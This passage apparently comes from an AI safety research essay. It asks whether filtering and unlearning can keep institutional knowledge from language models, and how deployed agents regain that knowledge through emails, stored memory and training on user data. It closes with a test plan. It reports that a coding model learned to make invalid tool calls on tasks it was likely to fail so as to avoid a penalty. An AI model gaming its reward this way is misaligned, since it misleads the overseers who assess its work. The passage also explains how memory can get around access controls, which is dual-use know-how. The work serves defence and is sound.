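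The same group reports in *The Silence of the Facts* (2026) that removing popular facts does more collateral damage than removing rare ones. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 11,600 facts, then applied unlearning to the most or least popular tenth and scored answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the right one. NPO lowered the score on rare facts by 0.21 and on retained facts by 0.05. For popular facts, the drops were 0.59 and 0.16, so forgetting and damage were both about three times as large. With gradient ascent, damage increased proportionally more than forgetting. Removing rare facts lowered their score by 0.34 and that of retained facts by 0.12, compared with 0.81 and 0.58 for popular facts.

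The choice of method can even reverse the relationship. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025), facts with many connections to other knowledge were hard to remove with the method behind "Who's Harry Potter", but the model forgot them most under gradient ascent with a KL term. On balance, popular knowledge from pretraining is harder to remove without side effects, but how much harder depends heavily on the method.

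If the same holds for institutions, unlearning would work worst on central banks, large ministries and big companies, whose workings matter most to anyone seeking power. It would work better on minor offices, about which an ordinary model may contain little information anyway.

### Facts that no single text states

Even if a filter removed every sentence that states a fact, other text might still imply it. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) showed that language models can combine such clues. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), the researchers fine-tuned models on examples that each gave only part of the information needed to identify a concept. The models could still learn the concept and use it in other tasks. The clues did not have to appear together in a prompt, because the models had combined them during training.

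An invented country shows how this could defeat a filter. Its banks answer to a body called the Harbour Commission, and the filter has deleted every sentence that says so. Other articles still report that the Commission fined two lenders, or that its chair appeared before parliament after a bank failed. If each clue is L times as likely when the Commission is the regulator as when it isn't, and the clues are independent, then after n clues

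$$\text{odds} = \text{prior odds} \times L^n.$$

With 20 other plausible bodies, the prior odds on the right one are 1 to 20. Suppose each clue is quite weak and only doubles the odds. Ten clues raise them to about 51 to 1 (a probability of 98%). If a filter removes nine in ten clues, an obscure regulator with ten clues in the training text is left with one, and the probability is only 9%. A famous regulator with 100 clues keeps ten, so the probability is still 98%. These figures are too high because real clues overlap and models don't combine them perfectly, but the same filter could plausibly hide an obscure institution and fail to hide a famous one.

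A person's name is harder to infer than an organisation's function. The sentence "the head of the port authority opened a new terminal" is equally likely whatever that person is called, so L is 1 and even a thousand such sentences provide no evidence of the name. But "Ms Okafor opened the new terminal" is a clue, even though it mentions neither the authority nor her job. To keep the model from inferring her name, the filter would have to remove sentences like this too.

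Later studies report related abilities. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a model that, after fine-tuning on insecure code, could say that its code was insecure. Another model behaved as if it lived in the nineteenth century after training on bird names from that period. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) treats a model's ability to describe its own trained behaviour as the same type of inference that Treutlein's group found. These results make the finding more believable, but they don't repeat the original experiment and mostly concern how a model behaves or describes itself.

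Fine-tuning also makes the task easier than pretraining would, because it presents the clues in a small, focused dataset rather than scattered among billions of unrelated sentences. The closest evidence from pretraining is Marosi and Antal's experiment with national capitals, in which models partly learned to match capitals to countries even though the researchers had withheld the direct examples.

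Inference also makes unlearning harder. Deep unlearning means removing a fact so that the model can't deduce it from the facts it retains. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tests this with family relationships, which follow strict rules. Removing one fact could require removing more than ten others, and none of the four methods tested succeeded for even a single fact. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes the task as working backwards from the target fact to find which supporting facts to remove.

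A model can sometimes deduce a removed fact about an organisation from the facts that remain, as it can with a family tree. Suppose it knows that Mr Adeyemi is deputy head of the port authority, that he reports directly to Ms Okafor, and that deputies there report directly to the head. It can then deduce that she is the head. To prevent this, a developer has to remove at least one of these three facts, and each may be useful for something else.

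### Where the filter should stop

Economic and institutional knowledge would be hard to filter out because it appears in almost every kind of text. When Rathi and Radford filtered medicine from educational web pages, they found at least some medical tokens in 77% of the documents. Money, work, law and government are probably at least as common. A recipe blog mentions supermarket prices, a software licence is a contract, and an article about a virus names the ministry that closed the schools. Removing every such document would leave little training text, but if a developer removed only textbooks and financial news, the model could still learn most of the general rules from the rest. Filtering individual tokens would waste less text, but the developer would have to decide which uses of ordinary words count as economics, such as "rent" in a novel.

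Kumar and Garrabrant point out a similar difficulty with human models. Designing public transport depends on human needs, so it is hard to specify the task without telling the system something about people. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who designed them. Roger also doubts that filtering will be easy. The filter must remove enough that a large model can't guess the forbidden facts, without harming its performance on related tasks. Developers have to get this right on the first try, because experiments on smaller models won't fully predict the result.

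Unlearning has the same boundary problem. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) argues that forgetting must cover every way of asking about a fact, including indirect ones, without spreading to neighbouring topics. After a model unlearns the Challenger disaster, the paper's test, SUITE, includes questions on other facts about that space shuttle, then on the shuttle Columbia and its own disaster, and then on more distant accidents and missions. A method called JensUn++ made fewer errors than existing methods, both in failing to forget the target and in forgetting too much else, so better methods can make the boundary more precise, at least around single events.

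Economics is a broad subject that overlaps with others, and many tests would not reveal how badly an unlearning method handles the overlap. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) found in *BLUR* that unlearning benchmarks tend to use forget and retain sets with very different content, which makes it easy to remove one and keep the other. In the experiment with law, for example, the overall MMLU score fell by 8 points, while the jurisprudence score fell by 39.

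Developers can remove parts of some subjects from a model with little loss of useful ability. Li and colleagues give the example of historical bioweapons programmes, which a model hardly needs to know about to help develop medical countermeasures. They contrast this with cybersecurity, where most knowledge serves both attackers and defenders. Economic knowledge seems closer to cybersecurity, since an auditor looking for fraud needs to understand the same accounts as the person committing it. Li and colleagues did not attempt unlearning even for chemical weapons, because they were unsure the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

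A developer could filter out a much narrower set of facts. The chemistry part of WMDP has 41 questions on sourcing materials, including how to get them outside regulated laboratories, and 15 on bypassing detection. These questions cover suppliers and the authorities that watch them, but only as far as one particular danger requires. Roger's facts about an AI lab and its leaders are similarly limited. Short lists like these are easier to filter than economics as a whole, and they contain more of the arbitrary facts that a model can't work out.

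The filtering experiments in earlier sections tested neither the broad nor the narrow version, so they don't show how much knowledge of markets and governments a filtered model would retain, or how much usefulness it would lose.

The indirect evidence counts against the broad version. A model would probably learn the general rules from whatever text remained, and the attempt to unlearn law also removed most of the model's knowledge of jurisprudence. The narrow version looks more feasible, and a fairly cheap experiment could test it. Researchers could train two small models, one on ordinary text and one on text with every mention of a few hundred officials removed, and ask both who holds each post. If the filtered model did better than guessing, then some names had leaked through the filter or the model had inferred them. Researchers could also check whether the filtered model can still describe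 what the offices do.

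## Deployed systems that receive outside information

Suppose a developer filters out most public facts about particular institutions, and a company that makes pumps uses the resulting model as an engineering assistant. At first the assistant reads only drawings and test results. Later the company has it order parts too, so it also receives supplier emails, invoices and approval rules. One rule lets Mr Lindqvist approve payments of up to €20,000. The assistant needs this rule for its new job, and no filter on public text could have withheld it.

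How much of the assistant's ignorance survives depends on how the company sets it up:

| Set-up | How knowledge returns | How long it lasts | What the developer can still claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, vetted inputs | In context, if vetting misses something | Until the task ends | The system has only what the filter and the vetting let through |
| Fixed weights, open inputs | In context | Until the task ends, unless the system can reread the source | The weights still lack the knowledge |
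| Stored memory | In context, in one task after another | Until someone deletes every copy | The weights lack the knowledge, and the memory lacked it when last inspected |
| Weights updated on deployment data | Acquisition, or relearning in an unlearned model | Indefinitely | Only what tests of the current version support |

### Fixed weights

With vetted inputs, someone checks each document before the assistant reads it. Like a filter on training data, this check can miss some of what it is meant to catch. A drawing may name the manager who signed it off, and a revision note may mention that the finance department rejected a more expensive alloy. A search for known names would catch the manager's name but not the remark about the finance department. Still, the developer can keep a list of everything the assistant has read, and an outsider can check that list.

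Such a list is less informative about an unlearned model, because a document without names could still prompt the model to produce names that unlearning had left in its weights.

Once the assistant reads supplier emails directly, nobody controls what it finds there. A supplier might mention that Ms Okafor heads the port authority and decides which pumps it buys. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues could answer questions from a passage in the prompt, so the assistant can presumably use this information too. The task doesn't change the assistant's weights, but the email stays in the mailbox, and if the assistant can search the mailbox, it can find the information again in a later task.

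### Memory between tasks

A system with stored memory writes notes during one task and reads them in another. Its weights don't change, so it still uses the information in context, but the notes can last for years.

Developers' documents show that such memory is now an ordinary product feature. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. ChatGPT's memory originally relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember something. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that builds the memory from many conversations without such a request. OpenAI introduced this process in 2025 and began releasing a more capable version in 2026.

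Anthropic offers a similar service, also called dreaming, to companies that build agents. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced the service, which reviews an agent's past sessions. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, each run takes an existing memory and up to 100 session transcripts, then merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds new insights. If each session contained 100,000 tokens of outside text, a run with 100 sessions could draw on 10 million tokens of it.

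Such a process might also produce knowledge that no document states. Suppose some emails show Mr Lindqvist approving small orders, while others show larger orders going to a director. The new memory could then contain a general rule about order size.

Removing a remembered fact from ChatGPT can take several steps. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and the user may also have to remove the fact from files and connected apps. The "Don't mention this again" option reduces later references to a fact but leaves its source in place, much as refusal training leaves knowledge in the weights.

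A developer has more control over the agents in Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*. Their memories are files, and a log records which agent and session each memory came from. The developer can make a shared memory read-only, restore an earlier version or delete entries from its history. The pump company could use these tools to confirm that the memory contained no approval rules on a given day, though the next session might add one.

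Companies have a strong reason to leave memory on. Anthropic reports that agents at Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, made 97% fewer first-pass errors with memory. This is Rakuten's own figure, not the result of a controlled experiment.

### Training on deployment data

If the developer trains the assistant on the company's emails, a filtered model learns what they contain. An unlearned model may also relearn facts that are not in the emails. The knowledge is then in the weights, so deleting the emails does not remove it.

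Whether a company trains on users' conversations depends on the product. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, the company may train on individual users' conversations unless they opt out, but does not train on business customers' data by default. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, which covers individual users, allows training on chats and coding sessions if the user agrees, and on conversations flagged for safety review. Its policy for business customers, *How do you use personal data in model training?*, rules out training unless the customer opts in or submits material as feedback.

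A pump company with a business account therefore most likely has an assistant with fixed weights, perhaps with memory. But if an employee pastes the approval rules into a personal account, the rules could end up in a later model's training data.

Some deployed models change quickly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes programming software, updates its coding model Composer. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens from users' interactions, turns them into reward signals and adjusts all the model's weights. It can release a new version as often as every five hours, and it is exploring versions tailored to particular organisations.

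This is reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The model does not practise reproducing users' documents, so it probably learns fewer facts per token than it would from ordinary fine-tuning. But it can learn things that no document contains. The training program originally discarded examples in which Composer had made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a penalty.

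In effect, training had taught the model a fact about how the organisation assessed its work. An assistant rewarded for each completed order might similarly learn to keep orders below €20,000 without reading the rule, so screening the company's documents would not prevent this.

Restricting fine-tuning to small updates offers only limited protection against the return of removed knowledge. Marosi and Antal restored the training targets for a withheld chess skill while training just one upper layer or a small LoRA adapter. The model needed 1.3 to 7.4 times as many tokens to learn the skill as when they trained all the weights, but still far fewer than a model starting from scratch. Using batches a quarter of the size raised the number of tokens by at most 65%.

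### Counting tokens

If the assistant reads 100,000 tokens of outside text per task, it reads 305 million tokens in 3,050 tasks, which takes 61 days at 50 tasks a day. O'Brien and colleagues used the same number of tokens to attack their filtered models, but they trained on each document twice, so the assistant would read as much distinct text in about 1,525 tasks.

When the weights are fixed, the total does not matter, because the 3,051st task starts from the same weights as the first. Any difference comes from the memory and documents that the assistant can read, and depends on whether they include the right sentence. The rule about Mr Lindqvist takes about 20 tokens, or 0.02% of the text in one task, and the assistant needs to read it only once to use it.

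If the developer trains on the text, both its volume and the share that concerns the withheld subject matter. The biology attack used only biology documents, while invoices and emails consist largely of part numbers, prices and greetings. Suppose 1% of the text describes how institutions work. Each task then supplies 1,000 relevant tokens, and reaching 305 million takes 305,000 tasks, or almost 17 years at 50 a day. A provider that trained one model on data from 1,000 such companies would reach that total in about six days.

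O'Brien's group used 305 million tokens, but learning may also require far fewer. Marosi and Antal's filtered model closed half its accuracy gap in the Rust programming language with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model needed to reach the same accuracy. The reduction would probably be smaller for company documents, because approvals are mostly separate facts rather than recurring rules like Rust's. A model would probably learn a rule that appears on every purchase order long before one that appears in a single email.

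### What withholding still buys

The most firmly established benefit of filtering is delay. Researchers have measured it in several ways, including the extra training that filtered models need to catch up. Marosi and Antal measured how far a model's background loss, its loss on everything else, must fall before the model reaches a given level in a skill. In chess models with 9.7 million to 3 billion weights, keeping only 10% of the targets for answering check meant that background loss had to fall by a further 0.29 to 0.49 nats. The delay changed little with model size.

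Results from models with 60 million to 1 billion weights also predicted the delays for six partly withheld skills in models with 7 billion, with an average error of 0.058 nats. A developer could therefore estimate the delay before paying for a large training run. But the estimate covers only learning in the weights, and a single email in the model's context can supply the missing fact at once.

Withholding information from training may also force a system to get it from a source that people can observe. Experiments support part of this argument, since harmless text did not restore the withheld biology knowledge in O'Brien's filtered models. If institutional facts behave the same way, the assistant must get them from documents that contain or imply them, and the company can record which documents it reads. This is less certain for an unlearned model, because related text can restore facts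 that the text itself does not contain.

The idea that anyone would notice in time is only an inference. One person reading 250 words a minute would need more than seven working years to read 305 million tokens. A program could search the text for a few hundred officials' names, but finding every passage that hints at how a budget committee makes decisions would be harder. Records may also be incomplete. OpenAI warns that the sources ChatGPT displays may not include everything that shaped an answer.

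The third possible benefit, that a filtered model would plan less well without outside help, is also an inference. Fabien Roger plausibly argues that a system would struggle to plan against people it knows little about, but the filtering experiments tested knowledge rather than planning. The closest evidence comes from Rathi and Radford, who asked models common health questions and had another model grade the answers. Models trained with token filtering scored at most a tenth as high for correctness as the unfiltered model. They would presumably also make poor medical plans, but an agent can look up the missing information or ask for it.

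The assistant could find out who approves payments by asking an employee. The question would leave a useful record, but it would look normal. Researchers could measure the benefit of filtering by giving filtered and unfiltered agents the same long task in a simulated company, first without documents and then with increasing numbers of them. The point at which the two agents perform equally well would show how much outside information it takes to cancel the effect of filtering.

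### Supplying knowledge to trusted users

A developer who withholds knowledge by default can still supply it to people with a good reason to have it. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes sorting sensitive topics by risk and setting a check on users for each category. A moderate-risk topic might require proof of identity, which costs less than $2 per user to verify, and a high-risk topic might require a biosafety certificate. The system would classify each answer while the model was producing it, and could refuse if the user lacked the credentials for that category.

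This would make it harder to split a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts, because the system would refuse doubtful parts by default. It would also link people's identities to their questions and could exclude researchers in countries without suitable certificates.

OpenAI announced a pilot for defensive security work in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). The application for its *Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity, an organisational affiliation and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission.

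This approach is less suited to institutional knowledge, partly because so many tasks need it. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question related to pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. A similar rule for companies, contracts and government would affect far more queries.

User checks also address the danger that a person might misuse the answer, whereas the developer is concerned about what the assistant might do with the knowledge. The employee who asks the pump company's assistant to order a valve is already trustworthy. Granting access by task would make more sense, so that the assistant could read the approval rules during a purchase and lose access once the order was complete.

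Removable modules could supply knowledge that changes less often. Roland and colleagues found that their model with 800 million weights performed as well in virology with all four GRAM modules on as with only the virology module on. Combining LoRA adapters made virology performance worse. An assistant might therefore use modules for contract law and customs rules at the same time. However, the researchers don't know whether knowledge would stay separated between modules after the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Current approval rules change too often to train into a module, so they belong in a database.

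*Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) describes a way to prevent unauthorised use of such modules. Authorisation comes from a trusted service outside the prompt, so a user can't turn on a private module by claiming to be a manager. If the authorisation is missing or malformed, the module stays off. The method protects only what the private modules have learned, because the public part of the model keeps everything it has already learned. Tools and retrieval systems need their own authorisation.

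Stored memory can undermine all of these controls. If the assistant copies the approval rules into a shared memory during an authorised purchase, it can read them during a later task when it isn't allowed to see them. The company could prevent this by making the shared memory read-only or by discarding the notes from each purchase.

### A test plan

The experiments suggest six tests for a developer who wants to make a claim about the assistant's ignorance:

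| Test | What the developer does | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Open-book questions | Asks about officials and approvals, with and without a relevant document | How much one document adds |
| Held-out facts | Fine-tunes the model on 800 withheld facts and asks about 200 others | Whether the weights already contain some of the facts |
| Learning curves | Trains the assistant and an untrained model on increasing amounts of relevant text | How cheaply the model acquires the knowledge |
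| Harmless updates | Fine-tunes the model on engineering text that does not mention institutions | Whether ordinary customisation restores anything |
| Combined tests | Fine-tunes the model, then repeats the open-book questions | Whether defences that work separately fail together |
| Retesting | Repeats the tests after every update | Whether the claim still holds |

The open-book test should include a realistic agent task. The developer can put the approval rule in one of several hundred emails, give the assistant a purchase to make, and see whether it finds and uses the rule without being told to look. Running the same task with the stored memory and again with an empty memory shows what the memory contributes.

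For held-out facts, the developer also needs a control set of questions about invented officials. A model guessing at random on 200 four-choice questions will answer 62 or more correctly about 3% of the time, and 70 or more about once in a thousand tests. If the model scores well above its control score on the held-out facts, that is evidence that the knowledge is already in its weights.

A learning curve is necessary even when the assistant scores no better than guessing, because Marosi and Antal found that this score barely predicts how much training a model needs. The developer should record performance after 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million relevant tokens, not only at the end. Repeating this with the officials' names shuffled would show whether the model learns true facts faster than false ones.

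Training a large model from scratch for comparison is expensive, but smaller models can give a rough estimate. Marosi and Antal fitted a formula for acquisition cost to models with up to 431 million weights. When they withheld national capitals from models with 7 billion weights, the actual acquisition costs were 0.28 to 1.45 times the formula's predictions.

The combined test, fine-tuning followed by open-book questions, is likely to produce the worst result, because none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood it. The fine-tuning should include both a deliberate attack and the kind of update that customers will make, such as training on their own engineering reports.

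Frequent updates make retesting difficult. Jackson and colleagues check each new version of Composer for significant regressions before releasing it. These checks can detect lost abilities, but a developer who withholds knowledge also has to look for gained ones. A full attack like O'Brien's, which took 17 hours, would not fit into a five-hour update cycle. The developer could run the questions before each release, then measure learning curves and run long attacks only once a week or when a version's score rises.

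The developer also needs to compare each version with the first release, not only with the previous version. A model updated every five hours changes about 34 times a week. If every update raised the score by 0.2 percentage points, no single change would stand out, but the score would rise by almost 7 points in a week. The pass mark also matters with this many tests. If the developer used 200 new questions each time and treated 62 or more correct answers as a warning, a model that knew nothing would set off about one false alarm a week.
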